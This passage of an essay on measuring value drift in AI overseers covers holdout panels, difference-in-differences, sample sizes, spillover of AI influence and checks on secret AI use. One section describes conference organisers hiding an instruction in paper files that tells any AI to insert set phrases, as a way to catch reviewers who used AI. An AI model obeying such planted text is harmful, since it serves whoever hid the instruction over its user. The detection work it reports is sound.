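The cookie-day method would reverse this by having a few holdout members work with the assistant for a day on the same cases as the exposed panel. Both groups would have the same help, so the remaining difference would reflect their different histories, including the exposed panel's practice with the tool. The advantage is that working overseers would not need a break. Google can put a browser back in the pool because one unusual day hardly affects a long history of ordinary ones, but people may not recover so easily. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, five-minute conversations with a chatbot may still have been affecting moral ratings two weeks later. To be safe, researchers would have to remove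 every participant from the holdout, and a holdout of 300 that lost ten members a month would be gone in two and a half years.

Sadeghi and colleagues at Microsoft note that the cookie-day method requires a large pool of users and changes to the testing system, so teams use it for only a few experiments. Their alternative, a form of difference-in-differences, needs only an ordinary A/B test, but it is more likely to give a wrong estimate when something other than learning changes the treatment's effect over time. The comparison of overseers has this weakness too. If a developer replaced its AI assistant in the third year and the gap between the panels then widened, the new assistant might be the cause, rather than the accumulated exposure.

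### Pandora's slow effect

People may take longer than three months to finish adjusting. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on almost 35 million listeners of Pandora, an internet radio service that pays for free music with audio adverts. From June 2014 to April 2016, nine groups each heard a different combination of advert breaks per hour (three, four or six) and average adverts per break (one, one and a half or two). A larger control group got Pandora's normal schedule.

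The groups differed less in how many adverts they heard than the experiment had planned. The heaviest schedule had 12 adverts an hour and the lightest had three, but those groups heard about 5.0 and 2.7 an hour, partly because Pandora could not always sell every slot and partly because the experiment covered only its mobile apps. Researchers who vary how much overseers use AI should expect a similar gap between planned and actual exposure, and would need to record how much people actually used it.

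By the final month, each additional advert per hour had reduced listening time by about 2.1%. Across the groups, listening time fell almost linearly as the number of adverts rose. Pandora can therefore estimate the effect of intermediate advert levels, which Facebook cannot do from its all-or-nothing comparison. A steady relationship like this is also harder to explain as chance.

The effect levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. At the start of the experiment, 1% more advertising reduced listening by about 0.02%, and by the end it reduced listening by 0.07%, so a test of a month or two could have underestimated the effect by a factor of three. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) studied a later Pandora experiment that changed the number of adverts for more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening again took more than a year to stabilise, but the effect on paid subscriptions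 took less than six months.

The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues found no clear build-up in the effect of a chatbot's occasional arguments for or against a policy. But Pandora's researchers would have seen only about a third of the eventual effect after eight weeks, so a trial of that length can't rule out slow growth. Values may not diverge in the same way as listening habits. Pandora's listeners heard adverts in nearly every hour of music and could respond by switching it off, while many of the chatbot's users never encountered the argument at all.

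### What would carry over to overseers

The platforms' most useful practice is to assign people at random before their first exposure. Facebook surveyed its users only once, nine years into the experiment, and could still make a fair comparison because the groups were random. Goli, Huang and colleagues also estimated the effect of adverts without random assignment, using ordinary differences between listeners, such as the number of adverts sold in their city. Those estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with data on millions of people. A developer could randomly assign new overseers to the two panels before their first day of work with AI, but not before their first contact with AI of any kind, which most adults have already had.

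A comparison of overseers would also need to run for a long time, as the platforms' holdouts did. If people's values adjust as slowly as listening habits did at Pandora, a developer would learn little from finding no difference after two months, and should plan for at least a year and preferably several. *SQR* (2018), a set of principles for online experiments, warns that companies leave many long-term holdouts running and eventually end them without having learned anything, and it advises starting one only with a clear objective. For overseers, the developer would write down in advance which questions both panels will answer and how large a gap would lead it to change its training or its working practices.

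Other parts of the platforms' method depend on advantages that an AI developer would not have. Facebook controls what appears in a person's feed, so it can remove adverts without the person's help. No AI developer controls what its overseers read on other websites or hear from friends. Even a platform cannot fully isolate a holdout group whose members interact with other users. In 2016 Twitter excluded a random 1% of its users from its new personalised timeline. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) points out that these people still saw posts shared by users who had it. The researchers expect this spillover to have made the measured differences too small.

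Twitter also used the differences between the groups to improve the personalised timeline, so the treatment changed partly because of the experiment. A developer that noticed drift in its exposed overseers would likewise want to correct the AI. That would be the right response, but later results would then come from a corrected system, so a shrinking gap could no longer show what the original would have done.

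Spotify notes that a holdout becomes less useful as its old version falls further behind the current product. Platforms can fix this by releasing everyone and choosing a new group. An AI developer might struggle to find replacements, since there will probably be fewer people each year who have had little contact with AI. It would have to keep the same people for as long as possible and accept that their work would look less and less like the exposed panel's.

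People in a platform's holdout give up very little. Facebook's no-ads users went without ads, which many people would gladly do, and they never had to agree to this or remember to do it. Overseers in a holdout would have to agree to avoid a useful technology, and they would know why. Knowing the reason could affect the results, for example if they came to see their role as protecting human judgment from the technology's influence and answered accordingly.

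The platforms' measurements are further from values than they may seem. Clicks and listening hours are behaviour, which a company can record without asking people questions. Facebook's survey asked people to put a price on a service, and the chance of a real payment led them to answer honestly. No similar payment would make someone reveal what they really think about hiding a father's diagnosis.

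Finally, platforms have very large samples. Even with more than 53,000 respondents, the Facebook survey could reliably detect only differences of about 10% or more in the median valuation. That measure is unusually noisy because each person answered yes or no to a single offer, and a longer questionnaire would get more information from each overseer. Even so, a developer with a few hundred people on each panel could not expect to find a small effect just by copying the platforms' methods.

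## How would drift be measured, and how many people would it take?

A developer can measure drift by testing two randomly assigned groups before one of them starts working with AI, then testing both on the same cases for several years. To detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, it would need about 240 people in each group if everything went well, or about 1,000 on more cautious assumptions. A company with thousands of raters could manage that. With a specialist team of 200 and a holdout of 20, a developer could reliably detect only shifts of about half a standard deviation or more, unless it found ways to learn more from each person.

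### Running the comparison

The developer starts by recruiting people willing to join either panel, and tests them all before telling anyone their assignment. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) explains why this order matters: if people react to the announcement of a change, its effects begin with the announcement. A recruit who learns in March that she will work with AI from June may spend April practising with a chatbot, and a first test in May would then miss part of the change.

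Next, the developer assigns people to the panels at random, preferably within groups of similar age, because young adults' values change fastest. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. The importance they gave to "an exciting life" fell about 0.05 points a year faster among people born from 1980 onwards than among those born before 1946. If one panel were mostly young and the other mostly old, this difference would open a gap of 0.27 points in five years even if AI had no effect.

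Overseers who work together also influence one another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on how access to AI affects people, recommends matching the unit of random assignment to how influence spreads. The developer might therefore assign whole teams instead of individuals. This would make the estimate of drift less precise, because teammates tend to change in similar ways. In teams of ten, a correlation of 0.05 between teammates' changes would raise the number of people needed by 45%.

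Once a year, both panels judge the same cases in the same week, alone and without AI, because using an assistant would mix its judgments with the overseers' own. The exposed panel repeats the test after a long break from AI, as in Google's post-period method, to separate temporary shifts from lasting ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, points out that members of a control group can use AI tools after hours, so everyone in both panels keeps a log of their AI use.

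Ratings from 0 to 10 need no interpretation, but if the panels also write out their reasons, someone has to score them. For the care-home dilemma, a scorer might judge how much weight each answer gives to the father's right to know. Scorers shouldn't know which panel wrote an answer, because those who expect AI to corrupt judgment may read corruption into the exposed panel's answers. Removing names may not be enough, since exposed overseers may have picked up phrases that give them away, even in an unaided test. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people discussed a problem with a chatbot and then wrote advice about it. Their advice shared more words with the messages they had received than with those the same chatbot sent to someone else about the same problem. One check is to have the scorers guess which panel wrote each answer. If they are right much more often than chance would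 predict, the ratings deserve more trust than the scores for written reasons.

The developer publishes its analysis plan before anyone sees the second round of answers. The plan specifies the main score, the cases that count towards it, how to treat people who miss a year, and how large a gap would count as drift. Without such a plan, an analyst who can choose among 20 unrelated scores has a 64% chance of finding a "significant" difference in at least one, even if AI has had no effect.

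### Choosing the cases

Anchor cases are dilemmas that both panels judge again in every test. Their content stays the same, so any change in the ratings must come from the people or from events around them. But people often rate the same case differently the second time. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 people rated six dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save five, then rated them again about a week later. Of all the ratings, 49% changed, by an average of 1.9 points on a seven-point scale, and 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. A single overseer's new answer to a single anchor case is therefore almost no evidence of drift, and the developer has to average over many people and, if possible, many cases.

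Memory can cause the opposite problem, because an overseer who recognises a dilemma may repeat her old answer to seem consistent, which would hide a real change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between rounds to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. A gap of a year should help more, and the developer can also use some anchor cases only in the first and last tests.

Fresh parallel cases avoid the problem of memory because each one poses a familiar conflict in a new setting. For example, the care-home dilemma might become one in which a family asks an interpreter to soften a doctor's words. If the exposed panel's verdicts have shifted on the anchor case but not on its parallels, the members have probably changed their minds about one issue but kept the same priorities.

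It is hard to write parallel cases that people judge equally harshly. Rahman and colleagues split a 57-item values questionnaire into three short forms and tried them on 100 people before the experiment. Scores on the three forms correlated well, at 0.79 on average. Yet for some values the average score differed between forms by up to 0.37 points, about as much as talking to AI moved the main score in the experiment. The researchers therefore gave the forms to different people in different orders. In a holdout study, both panels would take the same form in the same week, so any difference between forms would cancel out when the developer compared the panels, but it would still distort each panel's year-to-year changes.

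The tests also need factual items, because greater knowledge alone may change the exposed panel's judgments. Suppose its members have learned from their casework that most elderly patients want to hear the truth. They may now find it less acceptable to hide the diagnosis, even though they value honesty and family harmony as much as before. The developer can ask both panels how many out of 100 such patients would want to know, and compare their estimates with patient surveys.

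A stronger test is to give a random half of each panel a version of the case that includes the survey result, and the other half a version without it. If the panels disagree only when the result is missing, the likely cause is a difference in knowledge. If they disagree just as much when it is included, a difference in values is more likely, though some overseers may not believe the result they are shown.

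A general values questionnaire can supplement the cases, but its scores are easy to misread. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from their scores to show what that person puts first. The adjusted scores have to balance out, so when one goes up, others go down. After the AI conversations in the Rahman experiment, adjusted scores for concern for others fell, mostly because participants had raised their ratings overall while their raw ratings of concern for others had hardly changed. A developer that looked only at adjusted scores might have reported that AI was making its overseers care less about others.

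### What the subtraction does and what it assumes

With these scores, the difference-in-differences estimate is:

effect of AI = (exposed after − exposed before) − (holdout after − holdout before)

Each term is a panel's average score. Suppose news of a hospital scandal makes everyone less tolerant of concealment and lowers both panels' ratings of the care-home case by 0.8 points, while contact with AI raises the exposed panel's ratings by 0.3 points. Suppose also that the exposed panel happened to start 0.3 points higher.

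| Average acceptability of hiding the diagnosis | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed panel | 4.2 | 3.7 | −0.5 |
| Holdout | 3.9 | 3.1 | −0.8 |
| Exposed minus holdout | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A developer that tracked only its exposed overseers would conclude that they had become stricter, and might credit AI for it. A developer that compared the panels only at the end would find a gap of 0.6, twice the true effect. The subtraction removes both the effect of the scandal and the difference in starting points.

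The answer is correct only if both panels would have changed by the same amount, on average, without AI, an assumption known as parallel trends. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that the panels can still start at different levels. Random assignment makes the assumption true apart from chance differences. A developer that instead compared its overseers with people who had turned the job down would have to justify the assumption.

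The usual check is to test both groups twice before exposure begins and see whether they are already moving apart. Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often have low power, so they easily miss a real difference. A holdout study has the same problem. If it has just enough people to detect an AI effect of 0.2 SD, it cannot reliably detect an earlier divergence smaller than that, even one large enough to account for much of the result.

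### How many people

The number of people needed depends on how much each person's scores vary from one test to the next. If scores in two tests have a correlation of ρ, the change between them has a variance of 2(1 − ρ) SD squared, which is the quantity behind the calculation that Sadeghi and colleagues made for Microsoft's experiments. At a correlation of 0.7, the variance is 0.6. Burlig, Preonas and Woerman (2019), in *Panel Data and Experimental Design*, give a general formula for the minimum detectable effect. With one test before exposure and one after, it comes to:

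minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(0.6 × (1/exposed + 1/holdout))

Here "exposed" and "holdout" are the numbers of people in the two panels, and the result is in SD. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size. By this formula, detecting an effect of 0.2 SD takes 236 people in each panel.

Overseers are already at work and holdout members have to give something up, so a developer would probably want a small holdout and a large exposed panel. With ten exposed overseers for every holdout member, the developer would need 130 holdout members and 1,300 exposed overseers. Even with an unlimited number of exposed overseers, the holdout would need 118 people, because the average of a smaller holdout would be too uncertain.

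For a team of 200 with a holdout of 20, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.5 SD, and hiring more exposed overseers would barely lower it. Such a study would probably detect only an influence as strong as that of the moral-theory chatbots in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

These figures are optimistic. In the Dutch study, people's scores for a given value correlated at only about 0.53 between consecutive rounds, which were one to three years apart, and at 0.44 over the full 12 years. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* followed German peace activists and sympathisers and found correlations of 0.48 to 0.69 across gaps of three and a half years. Even when Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated dilemmas after a week, the correlations averaged only 0.66.

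The usual 5% threshold may also be too lenient. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect, and "AI has changed our overseers' values" would certainly be one. Some participants will also drop out. Of the 6,700 people who answered the Dutch values questions in 2008, only 1,599 answered in every later round, equivalent to a loss of about 11% a year. Those who stayed were older on average than the original group, and such selective losses can distort a comparison as well as weaken it.

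The table shows how each assumption affects the size of the study.

| Assumptions | People needed in each panel |
|---|---|
| Effect of 0.2 SD, correlation of 0.7, 5% threshold, nobody leaves | 236 |
| Same, but correlation of 0.53 | about 370 |
| Same as first row, but 0.5% threshold | about 400 |
| Same as first row, but 10% leave each year for five years | about 400 at the start |
| Lower correlation, stricter threshold and losses together | about 1,060 at the start |
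| Same as first row, but effect of 0.1 SD | about 940 |

A large labelling company could perhaps recruit panels of this size, but a developer that relies on a few hundred specialists in biology or computer security would need more people than it employs. It would have to get more information from each person.

One way is to use each person's first score to predict the last, instead of subtracting one from the other. The analyst then checks whether exposed overseers end up above or below the prediction. The World Bank's *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power* reports that this method, called ANCOVA, gives much more power than difference-in-differences when scores correlate weakly over time. At a correlation of 0.53, it would reduce the number of people needed per panel from about 370 to about 280. Another World Bank post adds that the two tests don't have to be identical, because the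 first only has to help predict the second, so the method suits parallel cases. But ANCOVA requires that the panels' starting levels differ only by chance, so it is safest with random assignment.

More rounds of testing also reduce the number of participants required. If every pair of tests correlated equally, two tests before exposure and two after would halve the requirement, from 236 to 118. But correlations between tests of values aren't all equal, as the fall from 0.53 to 0.44 in the Dutch study shows. Burlig and colleagues found that planners who assume equal correlations tend to end up with far too few participants in long studies. If an effect grows with time, averaging several tests after exposure also understates its final size, because the earlier ones pull the average down.

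Using more cases in each test may be the most promising way to reduce the number of people needed. Suppose ratings of one dilemma have an SD of 2.5 points, ratings of any two dilemmas correlate 0.2, and AI raises every rating by 0.3 points. On a single dilemma, that shift is 0.12 SD, and detecting it takes about 650 people per panel. If each person judges 20 dilemmas, their average ratings have an SD of about 1.2 points, because quirks of individual cases partly cancel out. The same 0.3 points is now 0.24 SD, and about 160 people per panel are enough. The reduction is smaller if AI affects ratings of only a few dilemmas, so the cases behind the main score should all involve the same conflict, such as honesty against harmony.

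### What an average can hide

Suppose AI moves half of the exposed panel 0.5 SD towards honesty and the other half 0.5 SD towards harmony. The average stays the same, although every overseer has changed. To detect this, the developer compares the variance of individual changes in the two panels. At a correlation of 0.7, it would be 0.6 in the holdout and 0.85 in the exposed panel. Detecting that difference takes about 260 people per panel, more than it takes to detect a uniform shift of 0.2 SD, even though each person has moved two and a half times as far. Counting the people who changed their answers would not work, because so many people change their answers within a week for no obvious reason.

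The developer can also split both panels by their first answers, for example into strict and lenient members. It should then compare strict overseers only with strict holdout members, so that regression to the mean affects both groups equally.

AI could also reduce the variety of opinion without moving the average. This would matter because disagreement among overseers is a useful sign that a case is difficult. Rahman and colleagues looked for this effect by measuring how far each participant's priorities were from the average of the rest of the group. They warn that a study large enough to detect a shift in the average may still miss a change in the spread. For example, a developer would need about 700 people per panel to detect a 10% fall in the standard deviation of its overseers' scores.

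A third possibility is that only a few overseers drift, but those few supply a large share of the judgments used in training. Suppose ten senior members of a 200-person team supply half of the judgments. If only those ten move, each by a full SD, the team's average rises by 0.05 SD, which no realistic study would detect. Weighted by the number of judgments each person supplies, the shift is 0.5 SD. Baker and colleagues stress that weighted and unweighted results answer different questions. The unweighted average measures what AI did to the typical overseer, and the weighted one measures what it did to the training data. The developer needs both, with the weights fixed in advance. But when ten people carry half the weight, the weighted average of 200 overseers is only about as precise as a simple average of 38.

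The developer could instead follow the ten senior members individually. At a correlation of 0.7, one person's score would have to move by more than 1.5 SD to stand out from the ordinary variation in the holdout. With ten people, there is also a 40% chance that at least one would exceed that threshold by luck. Giving these ten many more cases than everyone else would make their scores steadier, so the developer could detect smaller changes.

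### Checking the results every year

A developer would want to detect drift before the fifth year, so it will be tempted to test for a difference after every round, but each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If AI has no effect and every pair of rounds is equally correlated, five yearly tests at the 5% level have about an 18% chance of producing at least one significant result.

The simplest correction is to use a 1% threshold each year, which keeps the total risk at or below 5% but raises the required panel size from 236 people to about 350. Alternatively, the developer can save the formal test for the final year and treat an earlier gap as a reason to investigate, for instance by giving both panels a longer set of new cases. The developer should choose between these approaches in the analysis plan, before a worrying result can influence the choice.

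The opposite mistake is to treat a difference that isn't significant as proof that nothing has changed. Rahman and colleagues guard against this by reporting the minimum detectable effect beside each result that was not significant. A developer that did the same after finding no significant difference between 20 holdouts and 200 exposed overseers would have to report that it would probably have missed any drift much smaller than half an SD.

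## Can a group stay unexposed when AI is everywhere?

A holdout group can mostly avoid using AI, but it can't avoid AI's influence. Its members will read web pages that AI wrote and talk to relatives who consult chatbots, and some will use AI in secret. In practice, the group is only less exposed than the overseers, so the difference between the two groups' values will usually be smaller than the drift it is meant to measure. How much smaller depends on how AI reaches people and whether anybody can block those routes.

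### Four routes of exposure

People can be exposed to AI by using it, reading text it wrote, talking to others who use it, or living under institutions it has changed. An employer can limit exposure only during the working day. A residential programme, whose members live on site for months with restricted internet access, could also limit it on evenings and weekends.

| Route | What an employer could do | What a residential programme could do |
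|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Block it on work devices | Block it almost entirely |
| Reading AI text | Vet documents used at work | Supply vetted books, news and websites |
| Talking to people who use AI | Keep the panels apart at work | Limit visits and calls |
| Living under institutions AI has changed | Nothing | Nothing |

Nobody can shield a holdout group from AI's influence through institutions. Suppose hospitals start using AI to draft the letters that explain a diagnosis, and the letters are franker than doctors used to be, so families come to expect frankness. A holdout member whose father falls ill then encounters this expectation without having used a chatbot. If the change affects both panels equally, comparing them will not reveal it.

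Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, including roughly a quarter who did so daily, and 38% of those with jobs used them for work. Most non-users had no plans to start. But 60% of all adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they had. At least one adult in ten must therefore read AI text without using a chatbot.

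Filling the holdout with existing non-users would make it much older than most workforces. According to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*, 61% of Americans aged 18 to 29 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 or over. A developer could recruit only non-users and randomly choose half of them to start working with AI, but the result might not apply to the developer's younger workforce.

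AI text is harder to avoid than chatbots because readers often can't recognise it. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026. One page in ten showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did more than one in three of the pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The second figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and, as Pew Research Center notes, those pages aren't a random sample of the web. Still, people who follow the news or look up current questions mostly read recent pages, so AI text probably makes up closer to a third than a tenth of what they read.

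In early 2026 the detector flagged about 9% of pages on .com addresses, but only about 1% of pages on the .edu and .gov addresses of American universities and public bodies. Some of that 1% must be false alarms, since the detector had flagged up to 0.6% of such pages before ChatGPT existed. For now, a holdout that read only university and government sites would see little AI text.

### Influence passed on in conversation

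Lopez-Lopez and colleagues describe how AI might influence someone who never uses it. In their example, one family member becomes more certain about political claims after discussing them with a chatbot, and the rest of the household gradually gets used to checking claims less carefully. This is conjecture, with no data behind it. The closest evidence is about word use, which is much easier to measure than standards of proof.

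*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) looks for words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", in unscripted speech, where nobody can paste in a chatbot's sentence. The 2026 revision covers 737,083 hours of podcasts.

To estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers built a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of the use of other words. They chose the weights so that the average followed the use of "delve" as closely as possible over the six years before ChatGPT's release. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is the difference between the actual use of "delve" after the release and this average over the same period.

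The method works only if ChatGPT hasn't changed how often people use the comparison words. Suppose the synthetic control predicts "delve" in 50 of every 10,000 episodes, and the word appears in 72, an excess of 44%. If ChatGPT had also made the comparison words more common, raising the forecast to 60, the same 72 episodes would be an excess of only 20%. Yakura and colleagues excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to each word they studied, since speakers might swap one for another. They also kept only words that ChatGPT uses about as often as human writers do. Even so, they can't rule out that ChatGPT influenced the comparison words. The holdout has the same role as these words, but researchers have no similar measure for identifying people AI hasn't affected.

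In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). It was up by about 30% in education and business podcasts, but slightly down in sport. Its use later fell, and in science and technology it was 15% below the forecast in the last six months of data, which end in April 2026. The researchers suggest that speakers began to avoid a word known as a sign of AI, and newer ChatGPT models also use it less. Other words typical of ChatGPT, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above their forecasts.

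Many of these podcasters probably used ChatGPT themselves, and the study can't distinguish them from speakers who picked up the words from other people. It therefore shows that holdout members who listen to podcasts hear speech altered by AI, but not that hearing it changes them.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one word from each of several pairs, such as "mug" rather than "cup". They then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles before describing new pictures aloud, without the chatbot. Participants used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything about its word choice. The experiment shows that people can adopt AI's wording without realising it, but a three-minute gap is too short to show that the habit lasts.

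Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, tested whether people carry AI's wording into later conversations. They asked 97 people to answer five customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to be either warm and empathetic or formal and attentive to company guidelines. Each participant then discussed the work face to face with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. People who talk about the same complaints will share many words anyway, so the researchers compared each participant's speech with the words their own chatbot had used and with those the other version had used for someone else. The average overlap was 3.00 words per utterance with their own chatbot and 2.79 with the other. The difference is about one extra word in every five utterances. (The paper's own estimate of roughly one extra word in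 a typical 20-word utterance is hard to reconcile with these averages.)

In a second experiment, 20 teams worked on a puzzle while an assistant, presented to them as AI, played recorded hints. Teams became about 6 percentage points more likely to use the assistant's names for the main parts of the puzzle. But everyone on each team heard the hints, and the first experiment did not measure whether the interviewers' own speech changed. The studies show that AI users repeat its wording in conversations with other people, but not that non-users then adopt it.

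The studies make it plausible that AI's influence spreads through ordinary talk, but they don't measure how much of any change in moral priorities would spread with it. An overseer's vocabulary and values can change independently. For example, she could start saying "meticulous" without changing her mind about whether to hide a father's diagnosis.

### Secret use by people who agreed to abstain

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran something close to a holdout in 2026. One policy barred reviewers from using AI language models to assess submissions, while the other let them use AI to understand a paper and polish their review. According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, the conference assigned reviewers partly at random to compare the results. Everyone under the ban had either chosen it or said they would accept either policy, and reviewers who broke it risked having their own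 papers rejected.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked whether reviewers had used AI. They hid an instruction in each paper's file telling any AI to include two particular phrases in the review. The phrases came from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. The organisers identified 795 reviews written with AI by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use it, and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers.

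The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference. That total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the rate among those under the ban was higher. The check also caught only careless users, mainly people who gave the whole file to an AI and copied its answer. The hidden instructions were publicly known for almost the entire review period, so anyone who wanted to avoid detection could have.

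Crowd workers, whom researchers pay to do short tasks online, have weaker reasons to comply. For *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked workers to summarise medical abstracts, a tedious task that AI does easily. An estimated 28% used AI when there were no restrictions. When the researchers directly asked workers not to use it and disabled copying and pasting, an estimated 16% still did.

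The choice of participants can matter more than the instructions. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same survey on two crowd-work platforms and suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific but 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no suspected cases, compared with four among the 50 who hadn't been asked, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

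*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence. It compares chat histories shared by 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly with records of 712,930 completed tasks. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a task at least once, only 1% of the tasks involved it. The heaviest 5% of these users accounted for 64% of the cases. The researchers usually didn't know the rules, so most of the tasks may have allowed AI. But in 60 cases where the instructions clearly prohibited it and a payment decision was on record, every worker got paid.

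That 1% is encouraging for the yearly test, but not for the years between tests. All 408 people used ChatGPT every week, even though they did almost all of these tasks without it. A holdout member has to avoid AI for five years, at home and at work, while a crowd worker has to avoid it for perhaps 20 minutes and an ICML reviewer for a few papers. Almost all the evidence on compliance comes from these shorter, easier commitments.

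The main analysis should keep everyone in the panel to which the developer assigned them, including holdout members who secretly use AI, even though this will make the measured gap smaller. These rule-breakers may differ from the rest in patience, workload or attitudes to authority. The exposed panel contains similar people, but nobody can identify them because its members are allowed to use AI. Removing such people from only the holdout would undo the random assignment.

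### How spillover changes the result

Let *s* be the share of AI's effect on the exposed panel that also reaches the holdout. Then:

measured gap = (1 − *s*) × true effect

Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which an effect of 0.40 SD appeared to be 0.36 SD, or 90% of its true size, when 10% of answers came from AI.

Halving the gap quadruples the number of people needed, because sample size depends on the square of the effect. The table uses the earlier assumptions of a true effect of 0.2 SD, a correlation of 0.7 between tests and no dropouts.

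| Share of the effect reaching the holdout (*s*) | Measured gap | People needed in each panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 SD | 236 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 SD | about 290 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 SD | about 420 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 SD | about 941 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 SD | about 3,760 |
| 1 | 0 | no number is enough |

A developer that assumed no spillover and recruited 236 people per panel would have an 80% chance of detecting the drift if that assumption was correct. If half the effect reached the holdout, the chance would fall to about 29%. If the full effect reached it, the test would show zero drift, however large the actual drift was, just as it would if AI had changed nobody.

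*s* is a share of the effect, not of the contact. A holdout member might read a hundredth as much AI text as an overseer and still receive half the effect, if the first few pages cause most of it. In the experiments by Teng and colleagues, a five-minute conversation shifted a moral rating, so small amounts of exposure may matter.

Second-hand influence may also matter more than cheating. Suppose one holdout member in ten secretly uses AI as much as the overseers do and gets the full effect, while the other nine pick up a third of it from reading and conversation. Then *s* is 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓, or 0.4. Catching every cheat would lower it only to about 0.33, but protecting the other nine from second-hand influence would lower it to 0.1.

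The model by Tomašev and colleagues, in which social influence and individual learning both pull on a person's values, gives a rough idea of how second-hand influence would build up. Suppose that both pulls grow in proportion to distance, and that everyone around a holdout member is exposed to AI. In the long run the member settles where the two pulls balance, which gives:

*s* = social pull ÷ (social pull + individual learning)

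If the pulls are equally strong, half the effect reaches the holdout (*s* = 0.5). If only half of the people around a member are exposed and the rest are fellow holdout members, the social pull from exposed people is half as strong and *s* falls to about 0.33. If only one in ten is exposed, *s* is about 0.09. Nobody has measured how strong these pulls are for moral values, so these figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that a holdout is much better protected when its members live among other non-users than when they live with AI users.

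Spillover can also change during the study. Suppose AI's true effect is 0.10 SD in the first year, when 10% of it reaches the holdout, and 0.20 SD in the fifth, when 55% does. The gap between the exposed group and the holdout would be 0.09 SD in both years. The developer would conclude that the drift had not grown, even though it had doubled.

Spillover can also widen the gap. Some speakers avoid "delve" because it sounds like AI, and holdout members might likewise reject opinions they associate with chatbots. In that case *s* would be negative. If it were −0.25, a true effect of 0.2 SD would look like 0.25 SD, and 0.05 SD of the apparent drift would come from the holdout's reaction against AI.

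If the developer knew *s*, it could divide the measured gap by 1 − *s* to recover the true effect. With *s* at 0.5, a gap of 0.1 SD would become 0.2 SD. The margin of error would also double, so the correction would make the estimate less biased but the drift no easier to detect. Getting a trustworthy value for *s* would require a design that measures spillover directly.

### Checking compliance

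Supervision works well for short periods. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates study and write in supervised computer rooms with their phones put away. About 70% used AI in the rooms where it was allowed, and almost nobody did where it was banned. Banning AI doesn't require banning the web. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the group without AI could still search Google, with its AI features switched off and the main AI sites blocked. A developer could hold its yearly tests in a supervised room and use similar settings on work computers.

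The simplest check on people at home is to ask them whether they used AI, but their answers are unreliable. Veselovsky and colleagues identified 31 workers as AI users from strict signs, such as text pasted from ChatGPT's website, but only 11 of them admitted it. Xu and Malkin promised participants that admitting AI use wouldn't affect their payment, but nobody on Prolific admitted it, including the few whose copying and pasting looked suspicious.

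Chat histories provide stronger evidence, and holdout members could agree to share theirs. But about three-quarters of the people who gave their ChatGPT histories to Sehgal and colleagues also used another AI service more than once a month. A developer would need records from every service, and would still miss any account a member didn't disclose. Chat histories also wouldn't show AI summaries in search results or messages a friend wrote with AI.

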